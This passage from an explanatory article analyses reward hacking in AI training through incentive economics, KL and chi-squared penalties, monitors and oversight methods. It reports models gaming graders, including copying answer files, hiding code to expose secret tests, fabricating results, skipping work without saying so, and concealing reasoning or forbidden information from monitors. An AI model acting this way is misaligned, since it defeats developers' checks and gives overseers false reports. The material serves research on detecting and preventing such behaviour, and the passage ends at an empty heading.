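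The direct way to test whether an agent could have done the part it skipped is to assign that part as a separate task. Greenblatt did roughly this when he sent fresh agents to do missing work, and it often helped, so those parts weren't beyond the model. But a fresh agent also starts with an empty context window, so this doesn't show whether the first agent couldn't keep track of a long job or was unwilling to continue it. The cause is also unclear in the asynchronous conversion. Even after he explicitly told Opus 4.5 to remove the old functions and make everything use the new ones, it did only part of the work and didn't mention the rest. He suspects it may have avoided changing the tests that relied on the old functions because training had penalised models for tampering with tests.

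## How does the possibility of reward hacking change the best incentive?

When a worker on a wage games a performance measure, weakening the incentive is often right, and economists can calculate by how much. Under the same model, the best reward for a trained agent that games its grader can be the strongest possible or none at all, and with some hacks the strength makes no difference.

### Paying someone who can game the measure

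Suppose a client pays a file reviewer according to a score that he can raise in two ways. Each unit of real work $a$ adds 1 to the score, and each unit of gaming $b$, such as padding his report with trivial issues, adds $g$. Only the work has any value to her. Each activity costs him half its square, so if she pays him a share $\alpha$ of the score, his payoff before any fixed wage is

$$\alpha(a + g b) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$$

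He continues each activity until another unit costs him as much as it earns, so he chooses $a = \alpha$ and $b = g\alpha$. A higher share therefore increases work and gaming in the same proportion. The joint surplus is the value of the work minus both costs:

$$\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\alpha^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - \alpha(1 + g^2) = 0$, and so

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + g^2}$$

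| Effect of gaming on the score ($g$) | Best share | Work | Gaming | Joint surplus | Joint surplus if the share were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −4.00 |

At the best share, the average score is exactly 1 in every row, so the client can't tell from the score that the actual work has fallen from 1 to 0.1.

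The reviewer in this example is risk-neutral, so without gaming he would get a share of 1. Gaming alone is enough to weaken the incentive. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed more generally that a contract based on a measure other than the principal's objective usually fails to give ideal incentives, even when the agent is risk-neutral.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the formula for any two activities. If they are worth $f_1$ and $f_2$ per unit to the principal and add $g_1$ and $g_2$ to the measure, the best share is

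$$\alpha^* = \frac{f_1 g_1 + f_2 g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of numbers when drawn as arrows. The ratio $|f|/|g|$ corrects for a measure that moves a lot when little of value has happened. The cosine reflects how well the measure and the objective agree about which activity matters. In the reviewer's case the angle is 45 degrees when $g$ is 1 and about 72 degrees when $g$ is 3.

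The same angle determines how much of the ideal surplus remains. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) gives the fraction as $\cos^2\theta$, which is a half at 45 degrees and a tenth at 72, as in the table. The paper also restates a formula from Feltham and Xie (1994) that allows for noise. With risk aversion $r$ and noise variance $s$, the reviewer's best share becomes $1/(1 + g^2 + rs)$. If $rs$ is 1, noise lowers the share from 1 to 0.5 when nobody can game the measure, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 when $g$ is 3.

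A measure should be judged by the actions it encourages. Its past correlation with the objective can mislead, as Gibbons explains, drawing on later work by Baker. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect long-term investments that the share price reflects.

All of these results depend on how costly gaming is. Gibbons notes that the simple cost function leaves out competition between the two activities. If we represent it by adding a term $ab/2$ to the reviewer's costs and set $g = 3$, he does no work under any positive share, because gaming pays better and makes work too costly. The best share is then zero. Sears, an American retailer, moved to a zero share in 1992, when it abolished its mechanics' commission on repair profits because they had talked customers into unnecessary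 repairs. Doing one activity can also make another less costly. In an example from Budde, this allows a measure that rewards a useful and a useless activity equally to keep three quarters of the ideal surplus instead of half.

### When the agent's effort is free

In the wage model, gaming is harmful largely because the principal has to compensate the worker for the effort he wastes on it. A developer doesn't have to compensate a model for its effort. The calculations below, which are not results from the literature, use the same two activities to illustrate what this difference changes.

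Let the agent respond as before, with $\alpha$ units of work and $g\alpha$ of gaming, but assume that terms in the training objective restrain it and that these cost the developer nothing. She then cares only about the work and about any damage the gaming does. If each unit of gaming does harm $d$, the value to her is

$$\alpha - d g \alpha = \alpha(1 - dg)$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha$, so the best $\alpha$ is at one end of its range. If $dg$ is below 1, she should use the strongest reward that training can support, and if it is above 1, she should not reward the measure at all. With $d = 0.5$, she should use full strength when $g$ is 1 and no reward when $g$ is 3. The worker's best shares in those cases were 0.5 and 0.1. If gaming does no harm, full strength is best however easy gaming is. Padding a report might be nearly harmless, but faking a test result would not be. If she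 pays for the agent's computing, the answer from the wage case applies again, because gaming then wastes her money.

A moderate incentive can be best if harm grows faster than gaming, as it could when users can correct a few false reports but not hundreds. If an amount of gaming $b$ causes harm $d b^2/2$, an incentive of strength $\alpha$ has value $\alpha - d g^2\alpha^2/2$, and the best strength is $1/(dg^2)$. With $d = 1$ and $g = 3$, that is 0.11, very close to the economic answer.

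A KL penalty can also produce a moderate optimum, because it makes the agent's behaviour change gradually as the reward gets stronger. Suppose the reference model leaves the job unfinished in 89% of attempts, completes it honestly in 10% and fools the grader in 1%. The grader scores these attempts 0, 1 and 2 respectively, but only honest completion has any value.

| Incentive strength ($1/\beta$) | Honest jobs | Hacks | Average score |
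|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 22% | 6% | 0.34 |
| 2.2 | 35% | 31% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 6% | 93% | 1.93 |

As the reward gets stronger, honest jobs at first mostly replace unfinished ones. Later, hacks replace both, while the score continues to rise. The best strength is about 2.2, but a developer who saw only the score would go well past it. A stronger reward eventually becomes worse only because a hack scores more than an honest job. If both scored 1, there would always be ten honest jobs for every hack, and the strongest reward would again be best.

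### When a hack replaces the work

These models treat gaming as a matter of degree, but some hacks are all-or-nothing, such as rewriting a test file. Suppose honest work on a task passes with probability 0.2 and a hack passes with probability 0.6. If a pass earns a reward $R$, the expected reward is $0.2R$ for honest work and $0.6R$ for the hack. The hack's expected reward is three times as high for any positive $R$, so changing the size of the reward will not make a reward-maximising agent choose honest work. The agent will choose honest work only if that becomes more likely to pass than the hack, which could happen if the agent becomes more skilful, the task becomes easier or the grader becomes harder to fool.

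With a KL penalty, reward strength matters again, and weakening the reward reduces hacking on hard tasks but increases it on easy ones. Suppose the reference model hacks in 10% of attempts, and the hack passes 60% of the time on both kinds of task. On a hard task, where honest work passes 20% of the time, the best policy hacks in 45% of attempts at a reward strength of 5 and in 99.7% at a strength of 20. On an easy task, where honest work passes 90% of the time, the best policy hacks in 2.4% of attempts at a strength of 5 and in 0.03% at a strength of 20.

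Many developers include problems in their training sets that the model solves as little as 20% of the time. On a problem with a 20% solve rate, a hack earns more reward on average than an honest attempt if its chance of passing is even slightly above 20%.

Training can also favour a reward that the agent can earn reliably over correctness, even when nothing is wrong with that reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study training that adds a reward for a desirable extra, such as brevity, to a reward for correctness. In one version of their model, each reward is worth one point. A terse guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, so it earns 1.10 on average. A full solution is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so it earns only 1.01, and training favours the guess. Li and colleagues prove that group-relative training ends up at the terse guess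 from any starting point, under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for one success than for none, as long as a full attempt isn't certain to be right. The proof covers the average course of training in a model with three possible actions.

Language models showed the same pattern. After training with both rewards, Qwen3-1.7B answered a problem about remainders with only a wrong number, in eight tokens. Giving brevity a smaller weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. A safe weight may be hard to choose because it depends on the problem's difficulty, as it does in the three-action model. With half a point for brevity in that model, the guess earns 0.60 and the full solution 0.96. On a harder problem, where the full solution is right only 37% of the time, it earns 0.42, less than the guess. For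 the full solution to earn more than the guess, the weight has to be below 0.9 on the first problem and below 0.3 on the harder one.

Li and colleagues instead reward brevity only when the answer is right. In the example, the guess then earns 0.20 and the full solution earns 1.01. With Qwen3-4B, at least one of four attempts was right 58.1% of the time under this rule, compared with 22.0% when training added the two rewards together. Responses under the rule were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The rule depends on a trustworthy measure of correctness, because a hack that passes the check would earn both rewards.

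### Does hacking concentrate on hard tasks?

If agents choose whichever of hacking and honest work is more likely to pass, they should hack mostly where honest work tends to fail. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as searching logs and building data pipelines. One task requires finding certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them, using only two calls. A program outside the agent's workspace recomputes the correct result, and a separate set of rules searches the record of each run for exploits.

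Every task has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has more data, tighter time and memory limits, false leads and extra hidden checks, but the same exploits are available in both. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
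| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked more often on the hard versions, as we would expect if they were choosing between working and hacking. But an agent that only maximised reward would switch completely from working to hacking at some level of difficulty, and no model came close to doing so. The gradual rise seems more consistent with a policy that a penalty or other training keeps near its earlier behaviour.

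The hard versions also make honest work longer and less likely to succeed, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters. An agent trained with a length penalty might hack to save steps even if honest work were certain to pass. An experimenter could separate the two causes by making a task longer without making it harder, for example by adding more files of the same simple kind.

When Thaman linked tasks into chains, reward hacking rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that depends on a check the agent can't run itself. An agent may well be less confident in honest work there, but a hidden check should also make a faked result less likely to pass, so the agents weren't responding accurately to the benchmark's payoffs. Nobody was training them on the benchmark, so their behaviour must come from earlier training. One DeepSeek-R1-Zero run invented its performance figures and described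 this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model. R1-Zero was trained directly from it with reinforcement learning and had an exploit rate of 13.9%, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained from it mainly on supervised examples and had a rate of 0.6%. Thaman treats this as strong evidence about the two training pipelines, but not as proof that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference.

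The smallest exploit rates may be unreliable. Thaman describes ten instances of each of the four task families, with six scored steps per instance, so a single exploit should register as at least 1.7% within a family, yet some family rates are as low as 0.4%. The large differences between models are more reliable, and so is the effect of closing off the shortcuts with stricter checks and less access to files. Those measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In the choice between 0.2 and 0.6, they lower the 0.6.

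Evidence from a newer model supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

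| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so the model must have cheated every time it produced a usable result on them. This suggests that cheating is more common on long, hard tasks, but METR doesn't report cheating rates by task length, and a task with few attempts can lose all its data by chance. The lowest figure may also understate what the model could have done honestly, because it counts cheating attempts as failures even on tasks the model might have been able to solve without cheating.

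### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

A designer might hope for a proxy that no amount of training could turn against her. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define a proxy as hackable if an agent could change its policy in a way that raises its average proxy reward and lowers its average true reward. In symbols, with $J$ for average reward, there are two policies for which

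$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Very few proxies are immune to reward hacking. For example, a grader might score a thorough review 1, a careless review 0.9 and no review 0, when their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. This ranks the three correctly, but an agent that is always careless averages a score of 0.9 and a value of 0.5. An agent that reviews thoroughly four times in five and otherwise does nothing averages 0.8 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the score and lowers the value.

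Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or the true reward is constant. Useful unhackable proxies can exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Language models sample their outputs, so the first result applies to them, and practically every imperfect grader is hackable.

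The theorem does not show where training will lead. The review grader is hackable, but an agent that maximised the grader's score would always be thorough, as the designer wants. Li and colleagues therefore use the word "hacking" only for cases where even the policy with the highest proxy reward is worse than some alternative.

### How far to optimise

Even if nearly every proxy is hackable, a developer may still gain by optimising one up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study with models that are small by current standards. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on data labelled by this model and used them as the proxies. They then optimised a language model against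 each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

For the best of $n$ answers, the true score followed the curve

$$x(A - Bx), \qquad x = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $A$ measures how useful the proxy is at first and $B$ how quickly its errors catch up. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.25$, keeping the best of 6 answers gives a true score of 0.75, the best of about 150 gives 1.00, and the best of 22,000 gives 0.75 again. Larger proxy models allowed more improvement before the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the true score that the model reached at a given distance from where it started. The curves don't transfer directly to coding agents,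 because the true score came from another reward model and the proxies' errors resembled ordinary learning errors more than deliberate exploits of a test.

A developer normally can't see the true curve, so she needs another way to choose a stopping point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction, as the measure and the objective do in Gibbons's formula. Early in training, the agent can often move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the limits of which frequencies are possible and has to move along them, at a growing angle to the proxy's direction.

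Karwowski and colleagues assume that the developer knows the largest possible angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward. A change of policy at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy is then at most $\phi + \theta$ from the true reward, so it is certain to improve the true reward if $\phi + \theta$ is below 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when $\phi$ reaches $90^\circ - \theta$, which is 60 degrees if $\theta$ is 30 degrees and 18 degrees if $\theta$ is 72 degrees.

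They tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, where they could calculate every frequency exactly. Over-optimisation occurred in a minority of cases, and the rule avoided it, but it also stopped some runs that would have continued to improve. Nobody can list every situation a language model might meet, so the rule doesn't yet give a stopping time for training one. It does show that the right time depends on how wrong the proxy might be, which can't be worked out from the proxy's score.

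Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about the capability of agents whose fixed objective depends only on outcomes. Under certain conditions, virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to an outcome far worse than having no agent, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and receives a reward based on outages and simulation tests. An agent that acts at random would do little damage, since even getting a change accepted takes skill, but a highly capable one can search a vast range of strategies for whatever scores best. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids such outcomes and still produces something valuable.

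The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of its objective, with no penalty for departing from familiar behaviour. It therefore describes the far end of the curve and doesn't locate the peak for today's agents.

A KL penalty can also fail to prevent reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and examine how often the error is extremely large. Suppose the reference model produces a certain output once in a billion attempts, and the grader overrates it by 100,000 points. A policy that produces it once in a thousand attempts raises the average reward by about 100, although its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.013 and the rest of its output is no better than before. If the grader overrated the same output by 21 points, the gain would be about 0.02.

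Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, so that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving quality. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the errors consistent with light tails. A grader that can only pass or fail an attempt can't produce huge overestimates either. But hacks violate independence, because they score well without the agent doing the work, so the error in their score depends on their quality. The light-tailed result therefore doesn't cover them.

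### Proxies that agree with the goal until training starts

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) gives another definition of hacking. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition matches how designers choose proxies in practice, by checking that they track quality on existing behaviour, but it is open to the same objection as judging earnings by their correlation with the share price.

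Suppose a reference model completes a task honestly in 50% of attempts, fails in 49% and fools the grader into passing it in the other 1%. Because these hacks are so rare, the grader's verdicts have a correlation of 0.98 with true success. But an agent that always hacks would pass every time without doing the task.

Their remedy is a penalty on how far the agent's behaviour moves from the reference policy, with the distance measured by the chi-squared divergence, written $\chi^2$. To calculate it, one takes the proportional change in how often each thing happens, squares it and averages over the reference policy's behaviour. With the proxy measured in standard deviations, the agent maximises

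$$P - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $P$ is its gain in proxy reward. A weaker correlation increases the penalty. The distance depends on the situations the agent gets into as well as its choice in each one. This can matter for a hack that begins with one slightly unusual step, such as opening the grader's file, after which everything else the agent does looks normal. In four experimental settings, including the training of a language model on human feedback, this penalty prevented hacking better than a KL penalty on individual actions.

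Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent for the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. They prove that the improvement in true reward, again in standard deviations, is at least

$$rP - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

The first term is the improvement that the correlation would predict. The second allows for the worst effect that the rest of the change in behaviour could have. For the model that hacks in 1% of attempts, the two formulas give these results:

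| New policy | Gain in proxy | Change in true reward | $\chi^2$ | Laidlaw's objective | Liu's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds honestly | 0.98 | +1.00 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Always hacks | 0.98 | −1.00 | 99 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

The grader gives both policies the same score, but both formulas favour the honest one. For the policy that always hacks, the guarantee exactly matches the actual outcome.

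The methods differ more when the correlation is weak. In the same units, Liu and colleagues weight their penalty by $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ relative to the proxy. When $r$ is 0.1, this weight is about 10, compared with about 1 for Laidlaw and colleagues. In five environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case rewards, as expected, because it optimises for them. It also had higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

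Both methods require the developer to estimate $r$ for a true reward she can't observe. Like the KL penalty, they also discourage honest behaviour that is rare in the reference policy. If the reference model finds a correct method once in a hundred attempts, an agent that always uses that method has a $\chi^2$ divergence of 99 from the reference policy, the same as for the hack in the table. On hard tasks, where honest success is rare, the penalty that blocks the hack may therefore also block the correct solution.

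## When do checks and penalties deter reward hacking?

A developer who can recognise a hack can penalise the hack itself instead of all unusual behaviour. The economist Gary Becker worked out in 1968 when punishment is enough to deter crime. Someone who weighs up the consequences won't cheat if

$$qF > g$$

where $g$ is the gain from cheating, $q$ the chance of detection and $F$ the penalty, including any gain the cheat has to give back.

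### Checking a few files out of 80

Suppose a grader picks one of the 80 files at random and finds out whether the agent read it. If the agent read only 11, the check finds an unread file with probability 69/80, or about 86%. If the agent skipped only one file, the probability is 1/80.

Small omissions are hard to catch, but they may also gain the agent very little. If each skipped file gains the agent $s$, then skipping $m$ files gains $ms$, and the check catches the agent with probability $m/80$. Becker's condition becomes $F > 80s$ for every $m$. If a length penalty makes each skipped file worth 0.001 points, any penalty above 0.08 points deters the agent from skipping one file or 69.

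This no longer works when one file is much harder than the rest. If skipping it saves 0.2 points, the penalty has to exceed 16. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 tended to skip such parts. A grader that can identify the hard file can check it more often, and if it checks that file half the time, any penalty above 0.4 is enough.

Ten random checks across 80 files catch a single omission 12.5% of the time and 20 omissions 95% of the time. With a flat penalty, an agent that has already skipped 20 files adds little to its expected penalty by skipping the other 60. Penalising each omission that the checks find makes every further skip raise the expected penalty. The penalty per omission then needs to exceed only $8s$, where $s$ is the agent's gain from skipping one file.

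Some work has no separate items to sample. Whether an argument is sound or a design sensible depends on the whole, so the grader has to make a judgment, and it will sometimes accuse honest work. If it flags a fraction $q$ of hacks and a fraction $f$ of honest attempts, the condition becomes

$$(q - f)\,F > g$$

In the earlier task, honest work passes 20% of the time and a hack passes 60% of the time, and a pass earns one point. If the grader flags 60% of hacks and 20% of honest attempts, the penalty must exceed 1 for honest work to score higher on average than hacking. With a penalty of 1.2, a hack averages −0.12 and honest work −0.04, so the agent does best by submitting nothing, assuming the grader doesn't flag an empty submission. If the grader still flags 60% of hacks but only 5% of honest attempts, a penalty of 0.8 is enough, and honest work averages 0.16 and a hack 0.12. If the grader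 flags honest work as often as hacks, no penalty makes honest work score higher than hacking.

### Where training differs from law

Courts can't raise penalties indefinitely. Offenders can pay only what they have, prisons are expensive, and a harsh sentence for a petty offence would be unjust. A developer faces none of these limits and could in principle check very rarely and impose enormous penalties. This works less well than Becker's condition suggests, for three reasons.

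A penalty in training changes a model only when one of the model's attempts receives it, whereas people can be deterred by reading the law before they act. If a task has about 80 files, every attempt skips one, and the grader checks one file at random per attempt, there is a 45% chance that none of the 64 attempts in a group is penalized.

Group-relative training also cancels the scale of a penalty, as it does with any reward. If 64 attempts score the same except for a penalty on one, that attempt has an advantage of −7.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. When the other scores differ, a huge penalty makes their advantages nearly equal. The table shows a group with two successes, one honest failure and one hack that the grader caught.

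| Attempt | Advantage with a penalty of 1 | Advantage with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each success | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| Honest failure | −0.30 | +0.56 |
| Hack | −1.51 | −1.73 |

With the larger penalty, training strengthens the honest failure almost as much as the successes, so the model learns to avoid getting caught but almost nothing about how to do the task.

Penalties can fail to deter reward hacking because training strengthens any behaviour that avoids them, whether the agent stops hacking or hacks in a way the grader misses. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for what a monitor found in its reasoning could teach it to conceal its intentions while it continued to hack. A developer who trains against a monitor may therefore lose a reliable way to measure hacking, which is a reason to keep some monitors out of training.

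The chance of detection can fall in ordinary use too. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for. They also seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents working on it had run their own reviews. He suspects that work polished to satisfy one reviewer also misleads a somewhat different one.

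### Penalising hacks or discarding them

In December 2025, researchers published a direct comparison of two uses for a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems whose flawed grading let the model replace the function that tested its code. The prompt named this function but didn't mention the flaw. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the flaw after 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time.

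The researchers then repeated the training with a monitor that looked for hacks. In some runs they gave flagged attempts a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, and in others they discarded those attempts so that the model learned nothing from them. They ran each combination three times.

With a perfect monitor, the final hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. Both models also solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw, which the researchers hadn't expected. Discarding was less effective because it removed successful hacks but kept attempts in which the model both solved the problem and replaced the test function, so training continued to reinforce replacing it.

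Results with imperfect monitors varied widely between runs. In most runs, the monitor either stopped hacking completely or allowed it to rise to between 40% and 60%. Hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and in one with penalties. The monitor's accuracy didn't significantly predict whether hacking would exceed 20%, but with so few runs, a real relationship could easily go undetected.

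Becker's condition explains the one failure with penalties. The monitor in that run was right 90% of the time, and a hack earned 3 points more than a wrong answer before any penalty. Even without allowing for false alarms, the penalty needed to be above $3/0.9 = 3.33$, but it was only 3. Hacks therefore earned 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, though it would also have taken more points from honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flagged.

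One monitor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so most of its mistakes must have been false alarms on honest attempts. Penalizing the attempts it flagged still protected against hacking, but the false alarms meant that the trained model learned much less about programming. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a monitor, since deterrence depends mainly on how many hacks it catches, and the harm to learning depends mainly on how often it flags honest work. Among monitors of equal accuracy, discarding flagged attempts left coding performance about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalizing them did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.3.

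Another monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Used as a penalty, it eliminated hacking in all three runs although it was only 80% accurate, whereas the monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors failed once. The probe may have picked up early signs of hacking. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, which suggests that the model was learning to evade the monitors. The researchers considered this evidence too limited to be conclusive. They tested only one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off, on problems far shorter than a typical agent's task.

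### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

Monitors can penalise only what they recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for some hacks without detecting them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to set up a hack in one step and profit from it in another. Under MONA, training judges each step only by its own reward:

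$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.8. The program then scores 0.4 against thorough tests and 1.0 against easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the easy tests by 1.8 to 1.3. MONA favours the thorough tests because it doesn't count the program's score towards the step of writing the tests.

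Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, training it ten times with each method. The ordinary agent learned to write valid but very easy tests. It earned more reward in training than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had first told the model to write incorrect solutions so that training would have something to improve, and they acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned.

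In a second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent passed the nationality on through the wording of its summaries, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost none. This agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed the nationality on the application. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without knowing the nationality, and the same change had no effect on its decisions.

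A mistake in one run suggests that the penalty did not cause this concealment. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent gained by mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on covertly. The model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before training began. The experiment still shows that a monitor can report almost no violations while the agent uses the forbidden information.

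MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In the file review, an overseer could disapprove of stopping at file 11, but a false final report is a single step and would still earn reward if the overseer believed it. The overseer also has to judge each step without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model did next, the loan agent learned to pass nationality to the copy.

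The method also lowers performance. An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate in advance will miss good strategies that nobody understands yet, such as the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would increase monitoring first. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so the results don't show how well approval would work over the hundreds of steps in a long coding task.

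### Checking whether the agent used what it found

A log can record that an agent opened a file, but not whether the file affected its work. The same problem arises with research agents, which answer questions by searching for information. An agent can earn reward by searching in the required format even if its reasoning doesn't depend on the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking.

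Their method gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages it means to use. The reward then has three parts:

- The agent gains a point for each valid citation statement and loses a point for each invalid one, averaged over its steps.
- The training software replaces cited passages with irrelevant text and measures how far the agent's probability of calling the results helpful falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead.
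- A judge model scores how well the cited passages support the final answer. As the agent improves, this score gradually gives way to one for whether the answer is correct.

The replacement test is a random check, because in the main experiments it covers only one step per attempt. A grader could check the review of the 80 files in the same way, by planting a bug in a randomly chosen file and seeing whether the review mentions it. An agent that opened the file without reading it would fail this check.

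Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and compared it with an agent that had the same search tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions each require several facts, a judge model accepted 78.0% of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers and 67.4% of the other agent's. The other agent made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and hardly ever opened the pages it found. Ma and colleagues also tested what happened when they replaced the contents of search results with a meaningless placeholder. An agent trained on format and answers often continued as if the search had succeeded, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

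The gain in accuracy depends partly on how answers are scored. Proof-of-Use had the best results on all seven general question sets when a judge model scored the answers, but on only four when the score was word overlap with the reference answers. The overlap measure is the more independent of the two, because training also used a judge model's scores as rewards.

The evidence about hacking is mostly indirect, since an agent might have good reasons to prefer one tool. The replacement test also measures whether the agent's verdict on the evidence changes, not whether its answer does, so an agent could learn to give accurate verdicts and still answer from memory, as long as its answer happened to agree with the passages it cited. Ma and colleagues limit the method to search tools, arguing that the effects of running code are easier to observe directly.

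### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

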